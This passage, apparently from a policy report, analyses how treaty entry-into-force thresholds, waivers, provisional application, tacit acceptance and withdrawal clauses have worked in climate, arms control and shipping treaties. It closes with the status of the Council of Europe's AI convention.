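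So each side of the industry effectively had a veto over the treaty. That makes sense if standards for yards are of little use without ships to send to them. The drawback was that two quite different groups of governments had to be willing to join at the same time, and the treaty entered into force more than sixteen years after its adoption in May 2009.

### Counting reactor capacity

The Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, which opened for signature in September 1997, sets up an international fund to help compensate victims of nuclear accidents. Its entry into force required five states with a combined total of at least 400,000 units of installed nuclear capacity, where a unit is one megawatt of a reactor's heat output. Like the three gigatonnes in Estrada's draft, this is a fixed amount rather than a share. A state can block entry into force by staying out if it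 holds more than *W* − *Q*, where *W* is the world's total and *Q* is the amount required. A fixed amount becomes easier to reach as an industry grows and harder as it shrinks.

The quantity suits the treaty because, after a serious accident, members pay into the fund mainly according to their capacity, at 300 special drawing rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account) per unit of capacity. The threshold therefore guaranteed a fund of at least 120 million special drawing rights, however many states contributed.

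The United States ratified in 2008 and added about 300,000 units. The other early members, Argentina, Morocco and Romania, had few reactors or none that produced power, so the convention remained some 90,000 units short. Only Japan and France had enough units to fill that gap alone. Japan ratified in January 2015, and the convention entered into force that April, more than seventeen years after it opened for signature.

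None of Japan's power reactors was running at the time, because of the shutdowns that followed the Fukushima accident, but they still counted toward the total. Under the convention, a reactor is included from when its operator first loads fuel until the operator has permanently removed it. This is reasonable for a fund that covers accidents, since an idle reactor full of fuel is still dangerous. A treaty concerned with output would need a different definition. A clause in an AI treaty could likewise count either the chips a state has installed or the computing they do.

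### Fixing the figures

A drafter also has to decide when to measure the quantity and whether the shares can change afterwards. Kyoto fixed them at 1990 levels, much as the Montreal Protocol had used 1986 levels. Newer data would have changed which countries could block the protocol. Between 1990 and 2000, American carbon dioxide emissions rose by about a sixth, while Russia's total greenhouse gas emissions fell by about 30%. Applying those changes to Kyoto's table, and holding every other country level, would have given the United States about 42% and Russia about 12%. After the American refusal, the remaining countries would have exceeded the threshold by only about 3 percentage points, so Japan as well as Russia could have blocked the protocol.

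The Paris table uses each state's most recent report as of 12 December 2015, so its figures come from different years. China's was for 2005. A report China submitted after the deadline put its 2012 emissions at about 11.9 billion tonnes, 60% more than in 2005. With that figure, China and the United States would together have held 44.6% of the total, so the old data considerably understated how close they were to a joint veto.

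Self-reported data can also be wrong. The UNFCCC table gives Sierra Leone 0.98% of world emissions, more than Spain or Saudi Arabia, which can hardly be right for a small country with little industry. It also lists 4.4 million tonnes for Niue, an island with fewer than 2,000 people. The parties accepted such figures because they needed a list that nobody would dispute, and a note says that the total is not an accurate estimate of global emissions. Errors of this size didn't affect the outcome, but one of them might have if the margin had been narrower or the total had included fewer states.

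The alternative is to let the shares change over time and have someone outside the governments measure them. The International Maritime Organization, the depositary for the shipping treaties, relies on a commercial database of the world's fleet. This is more accurate, but it can leave states unsure whether a treaty is about to bind them. In November 2015, new ratifications appeared to have taken the Ballast Water Convention past its threshold of 35% of world tonnage. After checking the latest tonnage, the organisation found that the treaty was still just short. A treaty could even enter into force without a new ratification if the fleets of non-parties shrank.

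Freezing the shares avoids that, and it suits a quantity that changes slowly or a treaty likely to enter into force soon. If states can build up or relocate the quantity within a few years, as they can with computing capacity, a frozen table may soon give vetoes to the wrong states. A clause could instead name a body to measure the shares on set dates, perhaps once a year, so that the threshold can be met only on a date known in advance.

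The clause also needs a rule for states that report nothing. Ukraine had not submitted its figures when negotiators adopted Kyoto, so they left it out of the total. Depledge calls the omission significant because Ukraine was a large emitter. Its roughly 700 million tonnes would have made up about 5% of the enlarged total, though Russia would still have been a blocking state. The Paris table has no data for Brunei, Equatorial Guinea, Libya, Somalia and South Sudan, which could still count towards the 55 parties but added nothing to the share of emissions. Leaving non-reporting states out of the total prevents a reluctant government from blocking a treaty by withholding its figures.

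## Keeping one missing state from blocking the treaty

Drafters set a participation threshold before they know which states will refuse to join, and sometimes they guess wrong. Correcting the mistake after adoption requires another agreement, so it is easier to write the original text so that the treaty can enter into force without a missing state. The usual drawback is that some states have to restrain themselves without the partners they hoped for.

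### Letting each state waive the conditions for itself

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in February 1967, bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. For it to enter into force, every state in the region had to ratify it and accept IAEA inspections. Outside powers also had to ratify two protocols, one for countries with territories in the region and one for nuclear-weapon states. But Article 28 let each state waive these conditions for itself, as FAS's *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* explains.

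A state waived the treaty's conditions by attaching a declaration to its ratification. Ecuador and Bolivia waived all of them in February 1969, and the treaty bound Bolivia the day it did so, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' entry on the treaty (1969). The treaty officially entered into force on 25 April 1969, once eleven states had ratified it and waived the conditions. Without waivers, it could not have entered into force before 23 October 2002, when Cuba became the last state in the region to ratify, according to NTI's *Tlatelolco Treaty*.

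A state that didn't want to go first could ratify without waiving the conditions. Brazil ratified in January 1968, but the treaty did not bind it until May 1994, according to *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Chile ratified in 1974 and was bound from 18 January 1994, the day Argentina ratified. These dates suggest that both countries were waiting for Argentina, Brazil's main regional rival, which had its own nuclear programme.

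In effect, each state chose its own participation threshold, which let Brazil appear committed for 26 years without having to comply. The waiver also works only if some states are willing to start without the rest. That was easier in Latin America because most of the states that waived the conditions had no weapons programme to give up. In the earlier example of ten states that would each rather leave restraint to the others, a state that waived the conditions alone would lose 2.5, so none would.

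### Letting the ratifying states decide, or lowering the threshold

A treaty can instead let the states that have ratified it meet and decide to bring it into force without the missing ones. The United States proposed this for the CTBT, but the negotiators left it out. The voting rule matters most. If the decision must be unanimous, any ratifying state friendly with an absent one can block it. If a majority is enough, a state that ratified to bind a rival may end up bound when the rival is not. The text can let outvoted states postpone their obligations, though the treaty then starts with fewer active members.

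A threshold that falls after a deadline needs no vote. Article 39 of the International Tropical Timber Agreement (2006) combined the two devices:

- To enter into force fully, from February 2008, the agreement needed producing countries with 60% of the producers' votes and consuming countries with 60% of tropical timber imports, as well as a minimum number of each.
- If it missed that target, 50% of each and fewer countries would be enough for provisional entry into force during the next six months.
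- If it missed that too, the UN Secretary-General would invite the governments that had joined to decide whether to start the agreement among themselves.

The agreement still did not enter into force until December 2011, almost six years after its adoption.

A falling threshold also gives a reluctant state a reason to wait. Suppose the ten-state treaty requires all ten ratifications for the first two years and only nine after that. A state that refuses gives up 6.5 a year, or 13 over the two years the treaty is blocked. It then gets 9 a year as an outsider instead of 6.5 as a member, so it recovers its loss in a little over five years. If the threshold fell after five years instead of two, recovering the loss would take thirteen years. A later drop therefore makes waiting less attractive, but each of the nine willing states loses 5.5 for every year of delay.

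These figures apply to states sharing a cost. If a state is ratifying because of a military rival, a lower threshold may remove its reason for joining, and it may refuse to ratify if it sees the threshold will fall.

### Starting with part of the treaty

Parts of a treaty can take effect at different times. Under Article 4 of the *Treaty of Tlatelolco* (1967), the nuclear-weapon-free zone at first covers only the territory of the states bound by the treaty, then expands far into the Atlantic and Pacific once all the original conditions are met. This division makes sense because Latin American governments could keep nuclear weapons off their own soil without help, but needed the nuclear powers' cooperation to keep them off the high seas.

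A drafter can apply the same idea to obligations. Reporting and inspections might start once ten states have joined, for example, and a ban only once thirty have. States would then learn something about one another's activities before giving anything up. However, early members would disclose information while their rivals did not, and governments may settle for the easier first stage and never reach the ban.

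Provisional application is a more common way to start all or part of a treaty early. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows it if the treaty says so or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way, and the obligations are legally binding in the meantime. Carlson gives the arms control example of New START, which limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The two countries signed it in April 2010 and applied some of its provisions before it entered into force in February 2011.

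Provisional application can last much longer than negotiators intend. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947, which set the rules for most world trade, operated provisionally for 47 years. It worked well enough that governments had little reason to bring it formally into force.

The main weakness of provisional application is that it is easy to end. Unless the states have agreed otherwise, a state can stop by telling the others that it does not intend to become a party. Domestic law can also make provisional application harder. Carlson notes that some governments could apply a treaty provisionally based on an existing ratification, while others would need a separate procedure. A legislature that has not yet approved the treaty may see provisional application as a way to bypass its approval.

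### What signatories owe in the meantime

If states have not agreed on provisional application, signatories still have the weaker duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state that has ratified has the same duty while it waits for entry into force, but only if entry into force "is not unduly delayed".

The Convention does not say how long a delay has to be before it is undue. The CTBT has been delayed for thirty years. Carlson argues that time alone does not make a delay undue, and that it also matters whether the delay is frustrating the treaty's purpose or has made the treaty less relevant. On that view, states that have ratified the CTBT are still bound by the duty, because most nuclear-armed states have stopped testing and the members continue to pay for monitoring. A government that wanted to leave could reasonably argue that the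 duty no longer applies.

Lawyers also disagree about which acts Article 18 forbids and which states it covers. In 2016 the five recognised nuclear-weapon states declared jointly that a nuclear test would defeat the CTBT's object and purpose. But states have never formally defined the forbidden acts, so it is less clear whether Article 18 forbids helping another state to test. The United States has signed but not ratified the Vienna Convention. Its government accepts many of the Convention's rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty, but doesn't specify which ones. A former senior official told a Senate committee in 2016 that the Senate had withheld approval of the Convention partly because Article 18 would let a treaty create obligations before senators had voted on it.

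Article 18 does not apply to states that haven't signed. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested six between 2006 and 2017. None of the three had signed the CTBT. No signatory has openly tested since the treaty opened for signature, but this is weak evidence that Article 18 works, because Russia, Britain and the United States had stopped testing by 1992.

The duty probably also does less for a treaty that caps a quantity than for one that bans an act. A signatory that keeps polluting at its usual rate does not prevent a cap from working later, whereas a single nuclear explosion is what a test ban is meant to prevent.

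### Building the monitoring system first

The CTBT requires its verification system to be ready on the day the treaty enters into force. The signatories therefore set up a Preparatory Commission in November 1996 to build the system, and they have paid for its work ever since. The commission's budget was $132 million in 2018. By March 2019, according to Carlson, it had certified 297 of the 337 monitoring stations and laboratories listed in the treaty. These facilities are used to detect the shock waves, sound and radioactive material that a nuclear explosion produces, and a data centre in Vienna analyses the results for member states.

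The network detected all six of North Korea's tests. It could not stop them, but it gave governments shared evidence for their responses. In 2016 the UN Security Council recognised that the system contributes to regional stability even though the treaty is not in force.

However, the treaty's executive council, which would decide whether to send inspectors to a suspicious site, will not exist until entry into force. Some members have questioned whether the stations should routinely share data before then. Carlson argues that they should, because a system can be ready on the first day only if its operators have practised on real events.

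Early monitoring also gives states some of the treaty's benefits without ratification. The United States receives the network's data as a signatory, and some critics call it politically and legally unsustainable to rely on the data indefinitely while refusing to ratify. But a working network also helps to answer senators who doubt that anyone can verify a test ban. Starting early still seems to have been the right choice, because a global network takes decades to build. If the signatories had waited for all 44 required ratifications, they would not have had the network when North Korea began testing.

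### Trying to rescue the CTBT afterwards

Carlson examined four ways of bringing the CTBT's provisions into effect without the missing ratifications:

- States could conclude a new treaty that repeats the old one with an easier clause. A short agreement declaring the CTBT in force among its members would avoid reopening the text, but some states might have to go through ratification again.
- They could amend the clause through a separate agreement, like the one on seabed mining in 1994.
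- The ratifying states could waive Annex 2, the list of 44, by adopting a protocol or resolution. Carlson describes this as giving up a right of their own, which would impose nothing on states outside the treaty. If they all then behaved as though the treaty were in force, he argues, "the law will follow the facts".
- States could apply the whole treaty provisionally. Carlson thinks this would need the agreement of the states that took part in adopting it, perhaps through another General Assembly resolution.

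Carlson judged all four unrealistic because each would need consensus among the ratifying states (168 in 2019), which he thought unlikely. If only some of them went ahead, the CTBT would split into two systems, one for states that considered it in force and one for those that did not. He also thought the ratifying states were highly unlikely to proceed without the United States, given its importance to the treaty's purpose and funding. It was also unclear whether starting without a state would increase or reduce the pressure on that state to ratify.

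The demand for consensus is partly political, since international law doesn't require every ratifying state to approve a protocol that would bind only the states that join it. But Carlson's fear of a split is reasonable, because the monitoring network depends on stations hosted by signatories that have not ratified, including China and the United States.

Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, which left one fewer state that might object to a waiver. The withdrawal also made a waiver less valuable, since France and Britain are now the only nuclear-armed states it would bind.

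The best time to agree on a waiver was therefore 1996, before any state had ratified the treaty relying on the strict clause. Carlson saw more promise in having willing states provisionally apply only Article I, the ban on testing, which would need fewer participants. He thought governments could launch such an initiative within three to six months.

### A threshold met on the last day

Even a threshold that no single state can block may be met too late to matter. The Kyoto Protocol's first emission limits expired in 2012. On 8 December that year, its parties adopted the Doha Amendment, which set new limits for 37 countries for 2013 to 2020. According to the UNFCCC, the amendment would enter into force ninety days after three quarters of the protocol's parties, or 144, had accepted it.

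By November 2017, when most of the period it governed had passed, the Doha Amendment had 88 acceptances, according to IISD's *Doha Amendment Reaches 88 Ratifications*. Germany, Spain and Sweden had submitted theirs only that month. Nigeria supplied the 144th on 2 October 2020, hours before the last date that would have let the amendment take effect within the period, according to Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020). The amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the final day of the period.

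The problem was that the clause also counted countries without new limits. Only 37 countries had new limits, so even if all of them had accepted on the first day, the amendment would have needed more than a hundred others that had nothing to do under it and little reason to hurry. Most of the countries that had not accepted it by October 2020 were developing countries without limits. The threshold was also far higher than the protocol's own minimum of 55 parties.

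The delay did little visible damage. By 2018, the 37 countries had together cut their emissions to 25.3% below 1990 levels, while the amendment required 18% by 2020. They did this without being legally bound, which suggests that the limits were not very demanding. A treaty whose members would comply only if others were also bound could not have survived such a delay.

### Treating silence as consent

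Shipping treaties once had the same difficulty with amendments. Under early conventions, an amendment usually took effect only after two thirds of the parties had accepted it, so it often required more acceptances than the original convention had needed. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to enter into force, according to *Conventions*, an explanation by the International Maritime Organization (IMO).

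Governments therefore adopted a procedure called tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object. Amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months. Under MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships, two thirds of the parties present and voting must first adopt an amendment, according to the IMO. The parties then have at least ten months to object. If fewer than a third of them do so, and the objectors hold less than half of the world's tonnage, the amendment enters into force six months later for every party that did not object.

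The air pollution annex to MARPOL has 108 parties. If amendments to it needed acceptance by two thirds of them, 37 governments could block one by doing nothing. Under tacit acceptance, 36 would have to object formally to block one by number alone. The thresholds are almost the same, but tacit acceptance prevents governments that are merely slow or indifferent from blocking an amendment.

Tacit acceptance works only among states that have already joined a treaty providing for it, so it can't bring a new treaty into force. It also makes the vote to adopt an amendment more important, because states that dislike the amendment have little time to stop it afterwards.

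The IMO's Net-Zero Framework, a set of amendments to the air pollution annex, ran into that second limit. It would set a standard for the greenhouse gas emissions of ships' fuel and charge ships that exceed it. Governments approved the draft in April 2025 and met in October to adopt it. The United States and Saudi Arabia led the opposition. During the meeting, many states supported a proposal to require explicit acceptance, according to *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), an account by the international shipping association BIMCO.

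Explicit acceptance would have made entry into force uncertain and probably much later. The draft also set fixed dates, including a first monitoring year from 1 January 2028, so with a late entry into force some requirements might have applied to a period that had already passed. The meeting never voted on the proposal. Saudi Arabia instead moved to adjourn, and governments voted 57 to 49 to do so for a year, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* (2025). The motion to adjourn needed only a simple majority.

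The 57 votes also suggest that the amendment might have failed even after adoption, since 36 objections could have stopped it. But some of those 57 states may not have been parties to the annex, and voting for a delay is easier than formally objecting.

The session did not resume as planned in 2026. The IMO's environment committee met in London from 30 November to 4 December and kept negotiating on the day set aside for the adoption vote. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reported that several delegations now argued that the annex could not include any mandatory payments. The American delegation threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported the framework, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026).

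The committee finished with a three-page outline for a new legal text. The earlier draft had two sets of emission targets from the start, while the outline begins with one set, which would split into two at an unspecified date. The outline would also let shipping companies that miss their targets invest in cleaner shipping, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into a common fund, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026).

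Under the outline, the rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than first planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030 (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Negotiations on the new text are due to continue in April 2027, and the adjourned session could resume that October.

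## Providing for states that stay out or leave

A treaty has to meet its participation threshold only once. The threshold ensures that enough states are bound when the first members' obligations begin, but after that it does nothing to bring in the states still outside or to keep members from leaving. Other articles have to do this, mainly by restricting trade with non-parties, setting terms for withdrawal and specifying what the remaining members may do if a member leaves or an outsider takes advantage of their restraint.

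### Trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, at first mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. Its entry-into-force clause, which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reproduces in *Article 16*, set a start date of 1 January 1989 if two conditions were met by then. The protocol needed at least 11 ratifications from states that together accounted for two thirds of estimated world consumption of the chemicals in 1986, and its parent convention had to be in force. States met both conditions in time.

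The original text in UNEP's *Article 4* restricted trade with non-parties in stages. Within a year of entry into force, members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties. Within three years they had to list products containing the chemicals, and then ban imports of those too. Within five years they had to decide whether it was feasible to ban imports of products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 they decided it was not.

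Members could exempt a non-party from the import bans if a meeting of the members found that it was complying fully with the protocol's limits and trade rules, and it had supplied data on its compliance. An outsider therefore had to accept the same limits as members to keep selling to them, so it gained little by staying out.

Trade restrictions work only if the members make up enough of the market, which the two-thirds condition helped to guarantee. In the earlier example of ten states, joining an existing treaty leaves a state 2.5 worse off. Suppose each member's trade ban leaves an outsider 0.5 worse off. A treaty that starts with three members can impose a loss of only 1.5, so it should not grow. If it starts with six, it can impose a loss of 3, so every outsider does better by joining and the treaty should grow to ten. The calculation leaves out the harm the bans do to the members themselves,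 which may make them reluctant to impose any.

Every UN member has since joined the Montreal Protocol, but the trade restrictions were only one reason. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the members had agreed to set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. Companies also found substitutes for the chemicals. South Korea, which exported manufactured goods and joined in 1992, is a more likely example of a country that feared losing its markets. Members rarely had to apply the restrictions, which could mean that the threat worked or that few states had much reason to stay out.

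### A weapons ban that could start without the main stockpiles

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they have. Any 65 states could bring it into force by ratifying it. This was an odd condition for a disarmament treaty, because it did not require ratification by Russia, which held about 55% of the stockpiles that members eventually declared, or by the United States, which held most of the rest. Neither was among the first 65 states to ratify.

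A share clause based on stockpiles would have been hard to write, since governments did not have to declare their weapons until they had joined. If the clause had required more than about 45% of total stockpiles, Russia could also have blocked the treaty alone.

The convention instead put pressure on outsiders through trade. It sorts chemicals into three schedules: chemical weapons and direct precursors with little or no commercial use (Schedule 1), precursors with limited commercial uses (Schedule 2), and precursors widely used in industry (Schedule 3). Members may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members, according to the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*. The same rule began to apply to Schedule 2 chemicals three years after the convention entered into force. Members may export Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members only if the importing government certifies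 that they will not be used for weapons.

Senator Joseph Biden pointed out at a hearing on 15 April 1997 that the American government had itself insisted on penalties for states outside the treaty (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997). The United States would become one of those states in two weeks unless it ratified.

### Why the United States ratified four days before the deadline

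The Clinton administration withdrew the Chemical Weapons Convention from the Senate in September 1996 because it seemed likely to lose the vote. On 31 October, Hungary became the 65th state to ratify, so the convention would enter into force on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. The White House then began to campaign in earnest. The Senate approved the convention on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, and the United States ratified the next day.

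Krepon, Smithson and Parachini (1997), in *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, conclude that only this fixed date made the White House and the Senate act. They worked for the Stimson Center, a research institute that supported the treaty. On the opponents' side, the Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* argued that the deadline was artificial because the United States could ratify later.

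Heritage was right about the law. According to the U.S. State Department's *Article XXI*, the convention takes effect for a state that joins late thirty days after that state deposits its ratification. But the members' first conference was due to open on 6 May and settle important rules, including exemptions that American industry wanted. If the United States had ratified on 30 April, it would not have become a member until 30 May, after the conference had ended.

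The trade restrictions seem to explain less. The Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that staying out would put about $600 million a year of American trade at risk. The Senate's Republican Policy Committee (RPC) replied in *Important Questions Remain* (1997) that the association's own upper estimate for exports was $227 million, or 0.38% of all US chemical exports. The two figures are fairly consistent, because the association also thought up to $426 million of imports could be affected. Still, the possible loss was small for an industry that exported $60 billion a year, and the ban on Schedule 2 trade would not begin until 2000.

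The association had also supported the treaty long before the deadline. Its directors wrote to the Senate majority leader, Trent Lott, in mid-April, appealing to the national interest without mentioning lost trade. In the Senate debate, however, a senator quoted a warning from the industry that it stood to lose "hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales", according to the record on the US government's GovInfo site. Opponents were calling the treaty a burden on business, so the warning may have been more useful in answering them than the sums would suggest.

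The politics, as well as the deadline, had changed since September. The earlier attempt failed two months before a presidential election, and the Republican candidate, Bob Dole, had come out against the treaty. By April the election was over, and Dole supported ratification. But the political change does not explain why the Senate voted in the last week before entry into force. The chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, Jesse Helms, had been holding the treaty back for months, and Lott had shown little urgency about overruling him.

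The deadline also helped the opponents, because Clinton needed a vote before 29 April and they could withhold it. He accepted 28 conditions, agreed to merge all or part of three foreign policy agencies into the State Department, and promised to submit changes to two other arms treaties for Senate approval. One of the 28 conditions bars inspectors from taking samples out of the United States. Krepon and colleagues feared that China, Russia and Iran would demand the same.

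A clause requiring US ratification would have removed the deadline, since the chemical weapons convention could not have started without the United States. The test ban treaty had such a clause. *U.S. Senate Ratification of the CWC* (Parachini, 1997) drew lessons for the test ban from the chemical weapons vote, which it took as proof of a basis for cooperation between the parties. Two years later the Senate rejected the test ban. That treaty was more controversial, but senators also faced no deadline for ratifying it.

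The opponents had tried to make US ratification of the chemical weapons treaty conditional on Russia ratifying first. This would have given the United States its own participation threshold, and if Russia had set the same condition, neither could have joined. The Senate voted the condition down, and Russia ratified in November 1997.

By July 2023 the convention had 193 members, which had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared, according to OPCW (2023), the organisation that implements it. Its count clause worked even though it did not require the two most important states to join. But both had already decided to give up their stockpiles, so joining required less of them than of a state that wanted to keep its weapons.

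### When a member leaves

A state can withdraw its ratification even before a treaty enters into force, as Russia did with the CTBT. Arms Control Law's *Palestine's withdrawal of its instrument of accession to the CWC (Part 2)* mentions a few earlier cases, in which states may have intended to ratify again with reservations. Such a withdrawal reduces the number of ratifications, so it can delay entry into force.

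Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty in force does not end merely because its membership drops below the number needed for entry into force, unless the treaty says otherwise. A treaty that needed 60 ratifications would therefore continue with 20 members. Article 55 covers only the number of parties, but falling below a required share of emissions or tonnage should not end a treaty either, because Article 42 allows a treaty to end only on grounds given in its own text or in the Vienna Convention.

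The remaining members can still end or suspend the treaty if they all agree, and most treaties let each of them withdraw. They can also cite a fundamental change of circumstances as grounds for leaving, but only if the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. International courts have been very reluctant to accept this argument.

Canada's departure from the Kyoto Protocol shows how little a withdrawal clause may hold a state to its promises. Once the protocol had been in force for a party for three years, that party could give notice and leave a year later. Canada had agreed to cut its emissions to 6% below 1990 levels, but by 2010 they were more than 15% above. Its environment minister said that meeting the limit would mean buying about C$14 billion of credits. Canada gave notice on 15 December 2011 and left a year later, 16 days before the end of the period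 in which its limit applied, so it never had to make up the shortfall.

The protocol was not in danger. Its remaining members still accounted for about 60% of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions, more than the 55% needed for entry into force. Japan, Russia and New Zealand avoided further limits more quietly, by staying in the protocol but refusing any for the period after 2012.

The Paris Agreement has the same waiting periods, which delayed the first US withdrawal much longer than the second. President Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017 but could not give notice until 4 November 2019, so it took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election. Under President Biden, the country became a party again on 19 February 2021, after 107 days outside the agreement. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the initial three years had passed, so only the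 one-year notice applied, and the second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026.

That month Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the UNFCCC, the Paris Agreement's parent treaty. Withdrawal takes effect a year after formal notice. Only parties to the UNFCCC can belong to the Paris Agreement, so if the withdrawal goes through, a later president who wants to return to the agreement will have to rejoin both. American lawyers disagree about whether rejoining would require another Senate vote.

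The other members of the Paris Agreement still account for about 80% of the emissions in the table used for its entry into force, and no other state left during the first US absence. Each member chooses its own target, so a government that objected to carrying more of the burden could weaken its target without leaving. A treaty with fixed limits on weapons would give members less room to adjust.

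### Releasing members when an outsider arms

Withdrawing from a treaty is a drastic response to a rival that never joined. In 2025 five states bordering Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) gave notice that they would leave the convention banning anti-personnel mines, which Russia had never joined. The convention had no provision letting them keep mines only for as long as Russia did, so they left it completely.

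An escalator clause allows a smaller response: members may exceed their limits if an outsider arms. The best-known example is Article 21 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930. Britain, the United States and Japan had accepted limits on their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy signed other parts of the treaty but refused these limits, which worried Britain in particular. Under Article 21, if one of the three believed that an outsider's new ships materially affected its security, it could increase its own tonnage after telling the other two how much it needed and why. The other two could then increase theirs proportionately.

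The clause allowed Britain, Japan and the United States to limit their fleets without waiting for France and Italy, either of which could have blocked a treaty that required all five countries to join. But it also allowed a dispute in one region to raise limits in another. If Britain built more cruisers because of France, Japan could build more too, and the United States might then feel less secure in the Pacific.

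Britain invoked the clause in 1936 to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap. We can learn little from this about whether the clause could have preserved the treaty for longer, because Japan had already walked out of the talks on a successor and the limits expired at the end of that year.

The United States, Britain and France signed the successor treaty in March 1936. It did not limit the total size of their fleets, but it capped battleships at 35,000 tons and their guns at 14 inches. It also had escalator provisions for raising these caps. The gun limit rose automatically to 16 inches because Japan had not accepted it by April 1937. Early in 1938 Japan refused to say whether it was building battleships larger than 35,000 tons, and in June the three members raised their limit to 45,000. Japan was building two ships of more than 60,000 tons. The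 members had guessed correctly that Japan was exceeding the limit, but not by how much, and an escalator clause is of limited use if members can't find out what the outsider is doing.

### A threshold that must stay met

A treaty can depart from the rule in Article 55 by providing that it ends if too few members remain. The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs needed forty ratifications to enter into force and would end if withdrawals left it with fewer than forty members. The Genocide Convention needed twenty, but would end only if withdrawals left fewer than sixteen. Neither has come close to ending this way.

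Such a condition takes effect when a member leaves, even if that state has not yet done anything the treaty forbids, and it releases all members completely. It does not cover a state that never joined and begins to arm. An escalator clause does, but each member has to judge the danger for itself.

The more the remaining members would lose by carrying on, the more a continuing condition protects them. In the earlier example of three states that must all restrain, ending the treaty after one leaves spares the other two a loss, at least for the period before they could have withdrawn themselves. In the ten-state example, ending the treaty would hurt the other nine, who would still gain by carrying on. The condition might still deter states from leaving there, because a state that left could no longer free ride.

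The deterrent fails if a state leaves for some other reason, such as a change of government. Suppose each member has a 3% chance of leaving in any year, whatever the others do. In a treaty with ten members, the chance that all of them remain after ten years is about 5%. With three members, it is about 40%. If the ten-member treaty ended only when fewer than seven members remained, it would have about a 75% chance of lasting ten years. But three states could then leave without ending it, so each would have a reason to leave before the others.

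A continuing condition also gives a veto over the treaty's survival to every state whose departure would end it. A state that dislikes the treaty can end everyone's obligations by leaving, and a state that is content with it can threaten to leave to win concessions. A share clause can give this power to a single large member even if no smaller member has it.

Drafters can soften this by giving the remaining members a choice. If one state leaves, each of the others might be entitled to suspend its own obligations or leave at short notice, while the treaty continues for those that want it. That protects a state whose rival has left, but the treaty may then lose its members one at a time. Drafters can also delay the end of the treaty after a departure, which gives the others time to bring the state back or agree on a replacement.

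The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. Any of the five could end the treaty for all of them on two years' notice, but no earlier than 31 December 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934. The other four were not left bound while Japan built freely, but they also lost the treaty's limits on one another. Britain, the United States and France agreed on a weaker replacement before the two years were up, but Italy did not join it until 1938.

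## What AI treaties and drafts already provide

The first legally binding international treaty on AI has a conventional entry-into-force clause, and states have not yet met its conditions. Two detailed drafts of a treaty restricting AI would prohibit much more, but neither sets a condition for entry into force.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The convention aims to protect human rights and democracy. It requires governments to ensure that AI systems respect principles such as privacy, non-discrimination and transparency, and that people can challenge decisions made with AI. According to the Council of Europe, it does not cover national defence or most research and development. It also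 sets no limit on training AI systems.

Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention before it can enter into force (Council of Europe, 2024, Article 30). It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait.

The EU ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). On 23 October it was still the only one of 21 signatories to have done so, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Even if four others had ratified the next day, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) calls the EU the convention's "first Party", but the EU will become a party only when the convention enters into force.

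The EU counts towards the five required ratifications because the clause counts signatories and the EU is one. On the wording of the clause, the EU does not count towards the three that must come from member states of the Council of Europe, because it is not a member state. The convention therefore needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

The EU's decision to join also reduced the number of states that can supply those three. All 27 EU countries belong to the Council of Europe, but the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) concludes that only the EU itself should join, because the convention overlaps so much with EU law. That leaves the Council of Europe's 19 other members, of which 15 have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Any three of the 19 would be enough, so none of them is a blocking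 state.

Under the decision, if the EU can't get the 27 votes it wants in the conference that will oversee the convention, the European Commission should propose letting EU countries join as well. But the conference will settle its voting rules only after the convention enters into force, so such a proposal would probably come too late to help meet the participation threshold.

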